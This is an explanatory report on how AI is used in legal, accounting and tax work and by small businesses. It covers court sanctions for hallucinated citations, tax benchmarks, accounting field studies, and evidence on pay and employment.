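Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It listed about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a slightly later figure of 2,203, apparently from the same database, including 1,264 from 2026.

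Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries. People representing themselves account for 885 of them, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. Many people without a lawyer cannot afford a commercial database and do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. But entries involving lawyers have also risen, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

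Texas lawyers' use of AI only doubled between 2024 and 2026, so adoption alone cannot explain this growth. Lawyers may rely on AI for more of their filings, and judges and opponents may be looking harder for fakes. The database cannot show what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings exist or how many errors went unnoticed.

Most entries in the database do not identify the AI tool, but of the 117 that do, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product made for lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using one such product, CoCounsel, and the federal appeals court warned that errors remain possible even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

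Most lawyers in the database escaped professional discipline. Vaquill AI found it in 116 of the 587 entries. Where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. The court called it a cover-up when somebody deleted the invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support.

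In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, another federal appeals court punished lawyers even though they had filed a motion to correct their errors. In the motion, they had neither disclosed their use of AI nor apologised. The court fined them $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and made their firm certify its filings for two years. It wrote that disclosure and an apology might have earned them a lighter penalty. For most lawyers, losing six months of work in a court would cost far more than the fine.

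Courts are also starting to explicitly require checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to Florida's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Texas has proposed a similar rule.

When a lawyer does not check AI's work, other people have to. Opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges search for cases that do not exist, which can take longer than confirming real ones. In a New York case reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, so a client can lose a lawsuit because of research the lawyer did not check.

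## Which work do accountants and tax advisers hand to AI?

Accountants and tax advisers use AI to research tax rules, prepare returns, keep books and help them advise clients, and the risks differ by task. An adviser who asks about a rule can read the source before relying on the answer. A tax return contains so many figures that a reviewer may miss an error before the return goes to the tax authority. Wrong advice may lead a client to sell a business or move abroad, and correcting a form would not undo that.

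Research is usually the most common use. In a 2026 survey of tax professionals who use generative AI, reported in Thomson Reuters' *Weekly AI workflows*, 69% used it for tax research, 57% for summarising documents, and 55% each for preparing returns and for advisory work. LexisNexis' *AI and the redesign of tax work* reports that 84% of 416 UK tax practitioners used AI for research in February 2026 and 68% for drafting. They preferred specialised tools, which both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell, for research and formal documents, and used general chatbots more for internal drafts and routine tasks.

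### Has AI tax research nearly doubled?

In Blue J's *2026 AI Tax Research Solution Outlook Report* (2026), 60% of the 1,000 US accountants surveyed worked at firms that had adopted AI for tax research, up from 33% in 2025. Blue J sells AI software for tax research. Its partner in the survey, CPA.com, sells technology to accounting firms and is a subsidiary of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for certified public accountants.

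The two years are hard to compare because in 2026 Blue J used an outside data agency and deliberately included more accountants from larger firms. Including more of them could raise the figure even if no firm changed its behaviour. If 30% of accountants at small firms and 60% at large ones had AI research tools, a sample with a quarter of its accountants from large firms would give 37.5%, and one with three quarters would give 52.5%. Adoption has probably grown, but the survey cannot show that it nearly doubled.

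Blue J's report includes this warning, but the press release, *Blue J and CPA.com Survey Finds AI Adoption Among Tax Firms* (2026), omits it. The press release also describes the 60% as accountants who use AI for tax research at least weekly, rather than as accountants whose firm has adopted it.

The share of accountants who use AI is larger than the share whose firms have adopted it. In the same survey, 80% said they used a general chatbot or a tax tool at least monthly. Blue J suspects that many use AI without their firm's approval, and recommends that firms buy a tax tool instead. Some of these accountants may work at firms that allow ChatGPT but have not bought any AI tools. Nine in ten had access to general AI tools for tax research, and 46% had access to tools made for tax.

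Other vendors' estimates range even more widely. Thomson Reuters found that 34% of tax firms used generative AI. Its headline figure of 86% is the share of users who use it at least weekly. If a third of tax professionals are users, about 29% of the profession uses it that often. CPA Trendlines' *Accountants Race to Tame AI before AI Outruns the Practice* cites a survey by Karbon, which sells software to accounting firms, in which 98% of accounting professionals used AI.

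The UK tax authority, HMRC, has better data on why advisers want help with research. *Agents, Small and Mid-Sized Businesses Customer Survey 2025* (Campbell, Earl and colleagues, 2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,860 tax agents, who deal with HMRC for paying clients. In the previous year, 93% had used HMRC's web pages, but only 55% rated the experience as good. Agents found the pages clear on simple matters but hard to search for unusual ones. One complained of having to read two hours of guidance to find one small point.

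HMRC's own digital assistant has not solved this problem. Of the agents surveyed, 37% had used it, and 51% of those users rated it poor. The assistant combines an automated chatbot with replies typed by staff, so the rating doesn't show what agents think of LLMs. The survey figures also don't show how many agents use ChatGPT.

### Do accountants who use AI finish the books sooner?

At the end of each month, an accountant closes a client's books by recording the remaining transactions, checking them against bank statements and producing the accounts. Much of this work is deciding which category each payment belongs in, and software with an LLM can suggest one.

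The main field study of AI accounting software is *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They worked with a company that makes such software, surveying 277 accountants, almost all of them users of the company's product, and analysing hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, only about 10% of the accountants used AI in their daily routines.

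Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week than those who did not. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) notes that the total number of different clients did not differ significantly between the two groups. For example, if two accountants each have 20 clients, one might work for 10 of them in a given week and the other for 15 or 16, so the second accountant's clients get more frequent attention.

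AI users also closed the books 7.5 days sooner, roughly two weeks after the end of the month instead of three. For a shop running short of cash, an extra week's warning can be worth more than the hours the accountant saves. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours less in a 40-hour week. They spent more of their time talking to clients and checking quality.

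The accounts also became more detailed. AI users sorted transactions into 12% more categories, for example by splitting payroll into wages, bonuses and benefits. Choi and Xie treat this as an improvement in quality, and the extra detail makes the accounts more informative if the categories are right. But errors can also add categories, as when software records client lunches as staff training, so the number of categories is weak evidence of accuracy.

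These comparisons probably overstate what AI did, because accountants and firms chose whether to use it. Suppose well-organised firms close their books four days sooner than others even without AI, and only well-organised firms adopt it. Then AI accounts for only 3.5 days of the 7.5-day difference. The comparisons could instead understate AI's effect if firms adopted it because they were falling behind. Choi and Xie acknowledge the problem in a public trial registry, where they describe a planned experiment that assigns accountants to AI at random.

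In a pilot of that experiment, accountants randomly assigned AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately than the others, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a post on an economics blog. This supports the direction of the results and is better evidence that the software helps with the task itself. It cannot confirm the 55% or the 7.5 days, because those depend on how a whole firm works.

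Experienced accountants used AI more selectively, relying on it more for sorting transactions but less for accruals, which are income and costs that belong to one month although the money moves in another. They also stepped in more often when the software reported low confidence in a suggestion. Less experienced accountants were more likely to accept a doubtful suggestion or ignore a good one, and they gained less. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, adds that the accountants used the tools mainly for bookkeeping and hardly at all for tax strategy, so the study cannot show whether AI improves tax advice.

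### Can AI prepare a correct return?

To prepare a tax return, an accountant or tax adviser collects the client's documents and enters the figures into tax software. Conventional software called a tax engine then calculates the tax by applying fixed rules, so an LLM can save time on the documents without doing any of the calculation.

Researchers have nevertheless tested whether LLMs can do the calculation too. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models all the information they needed for fairly simple US federal returns. The researchers work for Column Tax, which makes a tax engine. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* tested nine newer models in a more realistic setting. Each model had to fill in a workbook, search official guidance and notice missing facts. It could question a simulated taxpayer, who answered only the exact question asked. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026)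 tested tax research rather than return preparation, using questions written by tax professionals.

| Test | Task | Best model | Share with every checked item correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bock and colleagues, July 2025 | 51 returns with complete information | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% |
| Columbia DAPLab, returns for 2025 | 55 returns with some facts missing | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% |
| Vals AI, September 2026 | 193 research questions, mostly on corporate tax | Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% |

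In the 2025 test, an error of even one dollar on any of the main lines made the whole return wrong. Allowing errors of up to $5 per line raised the share of returns the best model got right from 32% to 52%. Many of these small errors came from applying the tax rates directly to a person's taxable income. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires people with less than $100,000 of taxable income to use a printed table instead. For a single parent with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 added 10% of the first $16,550 and 12% of the rest to get $2,789. The table gives $2,792, because it uses the same amount for all taxable incomes between $26,000 and $26,050.

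The newer models do much better, even though their test was harder in some ways. In TaxLab, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result on 81.8% of returns. The best score in the table is lower because a return can show the right tax while another field is wrong. Still, nearly one return in five had the wrong result, which is too many to file without review.

Claude Opus 5.5 made these errors about five times as often as usual in the deduction for medical and dental costs. A firm that knows where its tool is weak can check those parts of each return most closely.

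### How one wrong figure changes the tax

Errors larger than $3 often come from using a real figure in the wrong place. In another of Bock and colleagues' cases, a single worker with an income of $28,125 had bought health insurance through a government marketplace. The government pays part of the premium through a tax credit, and anyone who receives too much in advance must repay the excess with their tax return.

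The size of the credit depends on the worker's income as a percentage of the federal poverty line. For 2024 the law used the previous year's line, $14,580, but Gemini 2.5 Flash used the newer one, $15,060. The share of income people had to pay towards their insurance rose steadily from nothing at 150% of the poverty line to 2% at 200%.

| | Correct line | Model's line |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty line | $14,580 | $15,060 |
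| Income as a percentage of it (fractions dropped) | 192% | 186% |
| Share of income the worker must pay | 1.68% | 1.44% |
| Amount the worker must pay | about $473 | $405 |

The wrong line makes the credit about $68 too large, if nothing else limits it. The worker had to repay $69 on the correct return, so this error alone would cancel almost the whole repayment. The model also made other mistakes on the same form.

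A quick check might not catch such an error. A reviewer who looked up $15,060 would find it listed as the poverty line on an official page, and would spot the mistake only by knowing that the credit uses an older poverty line. Lawyers face the same difficulty when a chatbot cites a real case that does not support the argument.

### How well does AI prepare real returns?

A large pilot in 2026 used AI mainly to read clients' documents and enter the figures. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes Tax AI, a system that OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings built for a network of more than 30 US accounting firms. It processed 7,000 returns in one tax season. An accountant uploads the client's files, the system extracts the figures and passes them to a tax engine, and the accountant reviews the result. The system cites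 the source document for each figure it extracts, which should make checking faster.

The developers report that Tax AI saved accountants about a third of their preparation time and raised the number of returns they could handle by about 50%. These are probably the same result, since an accountant who spends a third less time on each return can prepare 50% more of them in the same hours. The developers also describe a senior accountant whose preparation time fell from 180 hours to 15, but this saving is much larger than the average, so it is a poor guide to what other accountants would save.

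The developers' accuracy figure of "up to 97%" is a maximum. At launch, a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields right, and six weeks later 86% did. But a return with 75% of its fields right still needs a lot of correction. The developers measured accuracy by comparing the AI's draft with the return the accountant filed, so any error the accountant missed counted as correct.

There was no comparison group, and the developers have a financial interest in the result. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it had taken an ownership stake in Thrive Holdings (OpenAI, 2025). Even so, a saving of about a third is plausible for this kind of work, because typing in figures from the documents for a complicated return can take eight hours.

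### Hard questions and long answers

Models are better at calculating corporate tax than at deciding which rules apply. In Vals AI's test, the best score was 88% for numerical questions, compared with 71% for questions about audits, penalties and conflicting authorities. Answers could earn partial credit, but any that missed an essential point got nothing. An LLM graded them using checklists that tax experts had written.

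One public question was about a tax that partnerships in New York and California can choose to pay on their partners' behalf. Each partner then gets a credit against their own state income tax. If the credit is $10,000 and the partner owes $7,000, New York refunds the remaining $3,000. California doesn't refund it but lets the partner use it against state tax for the next five years, after which any unused amount expires. An adviser who applied New York's rule in California would wrongly tell the client to expect a $3,000 refund.

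Only one of 18 models, Grok 4.6, passed every check on this question. Twelve scored zero, 11 of them because they failed the same essential check on how New York treats a partner with credits from several businesses. Some of these answers may have been right about the refund. The error might not matter for a client with one business, but it could change the tax due for a client with three.

The answers also take a long time to read. The experts' reference answers averaged 601 words, while Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 2,366. Each of Claude's answers took 29 minutes and cost about $13, which is little compared with the cost of an adviser's time. Paying an expert to read four times as many words and look for what is missing costs more.

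Among Blue J's survey respondents who had adopted AI tax research, the most common uses were advisory projects, at 44%, and tax planning, at 40%. AI is riskier for advice than for research, even when the adviser uses the same tool for both. An adviser can check whether a rule exists, but the right advice also depends on facts that the client may not have mentioned, such as a second business.

### Who is liable for a mistake?

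A client who has to pay more tax or a penalty because of an adviser's negligent mistake may be able to recover some of the money from the adviser, who cannot use the software as a defence. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that contained invented quotations and cited reports that did not exist.

In June 2026, the IRS explained how Circular 230, its existing rules for tax practitioners, applies to AI. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* stresses that the duties have not changed. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, practitioners must thoroughly review anything AI has written, including the facts, citations and calculations, before it goes to a client or the IRS. They must also understand a tool well enough to judge whether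 its output is suitable. If they cannot tell how the tool reached a conclusion, relying on it in written advice may be unreasonable.

Accounting Today's *AI due diligence and the new IRS*, an opinion article, argues that sending the IRS a citation or analysis from AI without independently checking it is a breach, even if the material is correct. Billing clients for hours that AI made unnecessary may also break the rules.

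A tax adviser can safely ask a public chatbot how a credit works, but uploading a client's file to it may be an offence. US law sets civil and criminal penalties for preparers who disclose tax return information without authorisation, and the IRS wants them to use only secure systems that their firm has approved. In Thomson Reuters' survey, 65% of users relied on public tools such as ChatGPT.

Other countries have taken a similar approach. Australia's Tax Practitioners Board (2026) issued guidance in July that applies its existing code of conduct to AI, including the duties to take reasonable care, keep records and supervise the work. In the UK, Tax Adviser's *AI in tax* reports on a webinar where speakers from two professional bodies concluded that using AI does not reduce an adviser's responsibility. HMRC has also issued guidance for developers who put generative AI into software for submitting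 returns, as described in ICAEW's *HMRC sets expectations for AI in tax software* (2026).

In the US, the people who run a firm must take reasonable steps to give staff adequate procedures, which for AI means training, secure handling of data and checks on outside tools. If they fail to do so through recklessness or gross incompetence, the IRS can discipline them even if an employee made the mistake. Many firms seem unprepared. In a survey by the software company Intuit that CPA Trendlines cites, 88% of accounting professionals had used AI for at least one client service in the past year, but only 21% of firms had an AI policy.

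## Do small businesses gain as much as large ones?

Small businesses use AI less often than large ones, and mostly for writing and marketing. Many owners say it makes them more productive, but trials suggest the gain depends heavily on the owner. In Kenya, an AI adviser seems to have raised profits at stronger businesses and lowered them at weaker ones.

### How AI use changes with the size of the firm

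Over the winter of 2025–26, the US Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI to its regular business survey. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly one in ten of those it asked. Using these replies, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI. These firms had 32% of all employees, so the average firm with AI had about twice as many employees as the average firm without it.

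The gap in AI use between large and small firms widened in early 2026. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with one to four. Use had grown since December among firms with 20 or more employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones.

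Counting firms can exaggerate the difference for the people who work in them, because a large firm may need only one user to count. If every worker had a 10% chance of using AI, independently of colleagues, 27% of three-person firms would have at least one user, compared with more than 99% of 50-person firms. The gap is indeed narrower in a survey of workers by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026). It found AI use of 43% at businesses with two to nine employees and 59% at those with 100 to 249. (The foundation's press release calls these shares of businesses, but the people who answered were workers.)

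Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that used AI did so in no more than three business functions. 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Among firms where workers used generative AI, 85% had workers who used it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents.

Few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. Only 2% said it had reduced employment, and 66% of users said AI only helped staff with tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Firms that used AI in more functions tended to perform better, but they were also more likely to have cut jobs. AI may not have caused the better performance, since a growing firm has more money and time to experiment.

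### What small firms use AI for, and why some refuse

The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) found that 46% of businesses with 1 to 499 employees used AI in autumn 2025, 15% planned to start within a year, and 33% had no plans to. The 46% is far above the Census figure, partly because the question counted use by any employee and included AI features in ordinary software. The Federal Reserve Banks also recruited firms through business groups instead of drawing a random sample, and the questions about AI were optional.

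Of the firms that used AI, 83% used it for writing or marketing, 51% for planning or analysis, and 38% for administration. About half were still experimenting, and only 7% had fully integrated it into their business. Among their owners, 71% said AI had raised productivity and 31% said it had raised sales, but 77% saw no change in labour costs. Between 2% and 3% of the firms had hired staff because of AI, and almost the same number had cut staff.

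The obstacles that firms report change as they adopt AI:

| Obstacle | Firms that use AI | Firms that plan to | Firms with no plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% | 25% | 17% |
| Finding or adapting suitable tools | 43% | 54% | 19% |
| Data security and privacy | 28% | 29% | 18% |
| Time | 25% | 37% | 12% |
| Cost | 21% | 32% | 13% |

Firms with experience of AI worry more about its accuracy than other firms do, perhaps because they have seen its mistakes. Firms with no plans to use AI mainly said that it did not apply to their business (56%) or that they preferred not to use it (30%).

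Owners' written answers help to explain these percentages. In 2024 the same survey had asked them to describe in their own words whether they used or planned to use AI, and for what. More than 8,500 replied, including people who work alone. In *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026) counted nearly 40% as either using AI or planning to, combining the two groups because many replies did not make clear which applied. One owner wrote, "I don't know how, and there is nobody to teach me." One restaurant owner saw no use for AI, while another used it for marketing and menu ideas, so "not applicable" may sometimes mean that nobody at the firm has thought of a use.

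In their replies, some owners said they had looked up legal or tax policy with AI and found the answers easier to understand than a search engine's, although one warned that the information was often wrong. A small health practice wanted a tool that met US privacy rules but found most such tools priced for large organisations. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Early Findings on Small Business Use of AI* (2026) quotes an owner who used AI every day, including to break down cash flow and work out the business's cost per hour. Other owners used free chatbots to proofread blog posts.

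In May 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,070 people who worked at businesses with 2 to 499 employees for the Chamber of Commerce Foundation. Half used AI at work. Of these, 64% used it mainly for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising, and only 6% to automate work with little human involvement. When AI saved them time, 59% did more or better work, 28% avoided overtime, and 23% took breaks or dealt with personal tasks.

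The foundation concludes that workers are using AI to get more done, "not to automate themselves out of a job". But it surveyed only people with jobs, so its results leave out anyone left unemployed by AI. The foundation belongs to a business lobby and is helping to bring AI training to 10,000 small firms, so it has an interest in finding that AI helps and that firms need training. About one worker in ten said they had been offered formal training.

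### An AI adviser for businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues measured how AI advice affected sales and profits. They recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, in trades such as food, farming and car washing, for a trial that ran from May to November 2023. Four in five had never used generative AI. A randomly chosen half could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions on WhatsApp, and the other half received an online business training guide.

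On average, the AI adviser had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that had been in the weaker half before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those in the stronger half may have done more than 15% better.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the split to what the owners did with the advice. Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar answers, which mixed generic suggestions with ideas suited to the business. The weaker owners more often followed the generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while the stronger owners picked ideas that fitted their situation. For example, one cybercafe began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

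A price cut can greatly reduce profit when margins are thin. Suppose a food stall spends 80 shillings making a meal and sells it for 100. Cutting the price by 10% halves the profit on each meal from 20 shillings to 10, so the stall has to sell twice as many meals to make the same profit.

The explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect, because the researchers randomly assigned who got the adviser, but owners chose which advice to follow. Struggling owners may have cut prices because they were desperate for customers, however good their judgement was. The result also differs from the trial in which AI helped weak law students improve their memos more than it helped strong students. A student can hand in a better draft almost unchanged, but an owner has to decide which problem to tackle and which suggestion to trust.

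GPT-4 is a very old model. A current model might prompt owners for their costs before recommending a lower price, which could help weaker owners avoid some bad decisions. Owners would still make the choice, so the gap between strong and weak businesses may have shrunk but not disappeared.

### What have later trials found?

In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Kim, Kim and Koning ran a trial with 515 fast-growing startups. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, every firm in the ten-week programme received access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. Because every firm had access to AI, the trial tested the value of knowing where to use it.

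Firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the other group and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. They earned 1.9 times as much revenue but did not want to hire more people. One of the firms, in field services, rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collectors as a chain of AI programs.

An ordinary café or plumbing firm should not expect its revenue to nearly double. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and a few big successes can raise the average a lot. For example, if nine firms earn $1,000 each and one other firm's revenue rises from $11,000 to $29,000, average revenue rises 1.9-fold even though the nine gained nothing. Startups also often begin with almost no revenue. One in the programme went from zero to $40,000 with four customers.

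Two trials may soon provide evidence on more typical small firms. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) describes a trial that will measure sales, profits and employment, with a final survey in 2027. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) is the registration for a Chilean trial, due to end in October 2026, of a short online course on generative AI and basic business practices.

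### Do cheap tools help small firms catch up?

A large company already employs lawyers, marketers and analysts, while the owner of a small one often does all of this work alone. A cheap chatbot might therefore help most in businesses that had no such experts before. OpenAI makes this case in *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026).

*Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (Wadman, 2026), an OpenAI report, estimates that at least four million Americans used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. Among people who already had a business, marketing and copywriting made up 26% of this use, and legal and compliance questions made up 10%. The report does not measure whether the answers were right or whether the businesses earned more, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the findings.

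Price no longer seems to be the main obstacle, since only 13% of firms with no plans to use AI gave cost as a reason. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, which uses payment records instead of surveys, also finds that falling costs have made AI more accessible. But businesses with employees still buy AI services more often than those without. Payment records don't include free chatbots, which may matter most to people who work alone.

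Some small firms have gained a lot from AI. Fed Communities' *Small business owners are using AI in some surprising ways* describes Protoqual, which processes tens of thousands of patient feedback forms a year for medical practices. AI lets it work with fewer employees and keep its subscription cheap enough for smaller practices. But a magazine looking for interesting businesses will find successful ones more easily than it will find owners who tried a chatbot and gave up.

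The opposite argument is that large firms gain more because they have the data, staff and training to find out what works. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised trials in which a large online retailer tested seven uses of generative AI. The effects on sales ranged from none to 16.3%. One trial, which added AI-written product descriptions to human ones, covered nearly 4.8 million consumers. The retailer could then keep the tools that worked and drop the rest.

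A small shop has too few visitors to run such a test. Suppose 5% of visitors to its website buy something, and better descriptions would raise this to 5.5%. The shop would need about 31,000 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 500 visitors a month, that would take more than ten years. The owner therefore has to guess which uses of AI are worth the money, and the Kenyan trial shows how badly a guess can turn out.

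Small sellers can get some of this advantage through the platforms where they sell. Some of the retailer's trials included products from independent sellers, and many of the owners in Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues' study used marketing tools that came with their platforms. A corner shop or a local accountant has no such platform to do the testing.

Training is harder for small businesses to get from outside. In Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses*, 93% of 1,256 owners said AI had helped their business, but only 14% were fully integrating it into their core operations and 73% wanted more training and resources. These owners had all taken part in the bank's own programme for small businesses, so they had probably received more help than most.

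Large firms therefore clearly use AI more than small ones, and they have probably learned more about where it is worth using. It is much less certain whether they also gain more profit per employee, because the surveys measured use and opinions rather than profit, and the trials did not compare small firms with large ones.

### Do owners use chatbots instead of accountants and lawyers?

In TechRadar's *SMBs are acting on financial advice from AI chatbots*, 70% of 500 small and mid-sized UK businesses said they often or always acted on AI advice about finance, tax or business before consulting their accountant. Ravical, which sponsored the survey, is a vendor with an interest in persuading accountants that their clients are looking elsewhere for advice.

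City AM's *Most businesses use ChatGPT before consulting their accountant* gives a similar figure of 64%. This is weaker evidence because it comes from a Ravical survey of 500 senior people at accountancy firms, who estimated what their clients do. ICAEW's *Are businesses expecting too much of AI* cites a survey by the expenses software company Dext, in which 77% of accountants and bookkeepers said they had seen more clients use chatbots for finance or tax advice.

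Owners who ask a chatbot first may still use an accountant. *Small businesses are using AI*, from the insurance seller Simply Business, found that 62% of owners had started using AI but remained cautious about relying on it for insurance and finances. The Federal Reserve Banks' survey comes closest to measuring whether AI replaces outside professionals. Among firms that use AI, 71% said it had not changed their spending on outside services, and no more than 18% had cut it. Those that cut spending make up at most about 8% of all small employers, and some may have saved on designers or copywriters rather than accountants and lawyers. The survey is a year old, so the share may have grown.

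Small businesses that use a chatbot for a legal problem often would not have gone to an adviser anyway. The Legal Services Board's *New research reveals the legal struggles facing small businesses* describes a survey of more than 10,000 small UK businesses from before ChatGPT existed. About a third had a legal problem each year. Only a quarter of the businesses sought professional help with one, and about half dealt with it alone or did nothing. Those that got help turned to accountants more often than lawyers, according to Legal Futures' *LSB urges Citizens Advice-style service for small businesses*.

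The value of imperfect advice depends heavily on what the owner would otherwise have done. Suppose a wrong decision about a contract costs $5,000, and a lawyer would charge $300 and get it right. If a chatbot leads to the wrong decision one time in 20, its errors cost $250 on average, so replacing the lawyer saves only $50 on average and exposes the owner to a possible $5,000 loss. But for an owner who would have decided alone and been wrong one time in five, using the chatbot reduces the average loss from $1,000 to $250.

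No one knows how often small-business owners get wrong answers from AI in practice. Das and colleagues' test of legal questions suggested that owners may get them more often than professionals using the same tool. Owners are also less likely to notice when an answer leaves out a deadline or applies another country's rule.

In Dext's *UK businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2025), half of 500 UK accountants and bookkeepers knew of businesses that had lost money because of wrong AI advice. In Australia the share was 63%, according to Accounting Times' *How AI tax and financial advice is costing Australian businesses* (2026). The losses there included overpaid tax, missed allowances and fines.

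These figures may overstate the problem, because an accountant who has seen just one bad case would answer yes. If every accountant had 100 business clients and 1% of businesses had lost money this way, about 63% of accountants would have at least one such client. Accountants also rarely hear about the times a chatbot gave an owner a correct answer.

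## Has AI changed professionals' pay and employment so far?

Studies that cover workers of all ages have found no clear effect of AI on employment. The most detailed study of pay, which used Danish records up to December 2024, found no clear effect on earnings either. It rules out large average effects by then, but not small ones. AI saves the average worker so little time that one would expect a small effect at most.

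### Did Danish chatbot users get bigger raises?

Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, legal professionals, financial advisers and office clerks, but not doctors. They linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at about 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of pay and hours. Most of these workers negotiate with their employer every year, so employers had time to reward chatbot users if they wanted to.

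Chatbot users did earn more than people of the same occupation, age, gender and experience who did not use chatbots and whose employers did not encourage their use. The difference was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged chatbots and about 4% for other users. The records show that this premium already existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which a survey from 2024 alone could not have shown. Economists once found a similar premium for workers who used computers, but others later showed that workers who used pencils also earned more, which cast doubt on whether computers had raised pay.

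A difference-in-differences comparison removes such permanent gaps, but it can mislead if users' pay would have grown at a different rate anyway. Records from before November 2022 allow a partial check. They show that users' pay was already growing slightly faster, and Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted their main estimates for this trend. After the adjustment, the estimated effect on pay was about zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Hours worked did not change either.

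This average includes people who had tried a chatbot only once, but pay also did not change for people who used chatbots every day or for those who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use. No single occupation showed a significant effect either, but these estimates are less precise, so the 2% limit does not apply to accountants or legal professionals taken alone. Workers' own impressions match the records, with 97.7% of users saying chatbots had not affected their earnings.

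The study does not show why pay did not change. Users might have overestimated the time they saved, or accepted easier work at the same salary.

### Did employers cut jobs?

Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots, which employed 43% of the workers, with those that did not. They found no difference in how total hours, total pay, hiring and departures changed, and the data rule out effects on hours larger than 2%. Employment of workers in their early twenties fell in several of the occupations, including the legal ones, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at the others.

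The survey reached only people working in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so it missed anyone who had already lost such a job and left the occupation. The researchers therefore used the records to follow everyone who had worked at these workplaces before ChatGPT was released, including those who later left. The hours of workers from workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not fall relative to those of workers from the other workplaces.

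### What did workers do with the time they saved?

Among users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 30% did more of the same task, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. An accountant who saves an hour on a letter and spends it on another client's file still works the same hours for the same salary, so the records show no change.

Some of the other work comes from AI itself. At workplaces that had taken steps to support chatbots, about 18% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8% at other workplaces. Legal professionals, for example, wrote rules for using AI. About 35% of the new AI tasks consisted of reviewing AI output or making sure its use was ethical and legal. About 4% of non-users also had extra work, many of them teachers who had to look for homework written by AI.

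The only clear change in the official records is that chatbot users switched occupations more. By December 2024, the time they worked in their latest occupation had risen more than non-users' had, by about 4% of a full-time job, which is equivalent to four more people in every 100 switching. The link was strongest for people who moved into IT support, and there was some sign of it for office clerks. There was no link among accountants, who need several years of education to enter the job.

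Pay rose 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other Danish workers. This is weak evidence that chatbots raised anyone's pay, because most of those other workers had stayed in their occupation. People often change occupation for a better salary, so a fairer comparison would be with non-users who also changed. Changing occupation may also have led people to use chatbots, since somebody new to a job has more questions to ask. The way the researchers chose their sample also means that it shows moves into these 11 occupations much better than moves out of them into worse-paid work.

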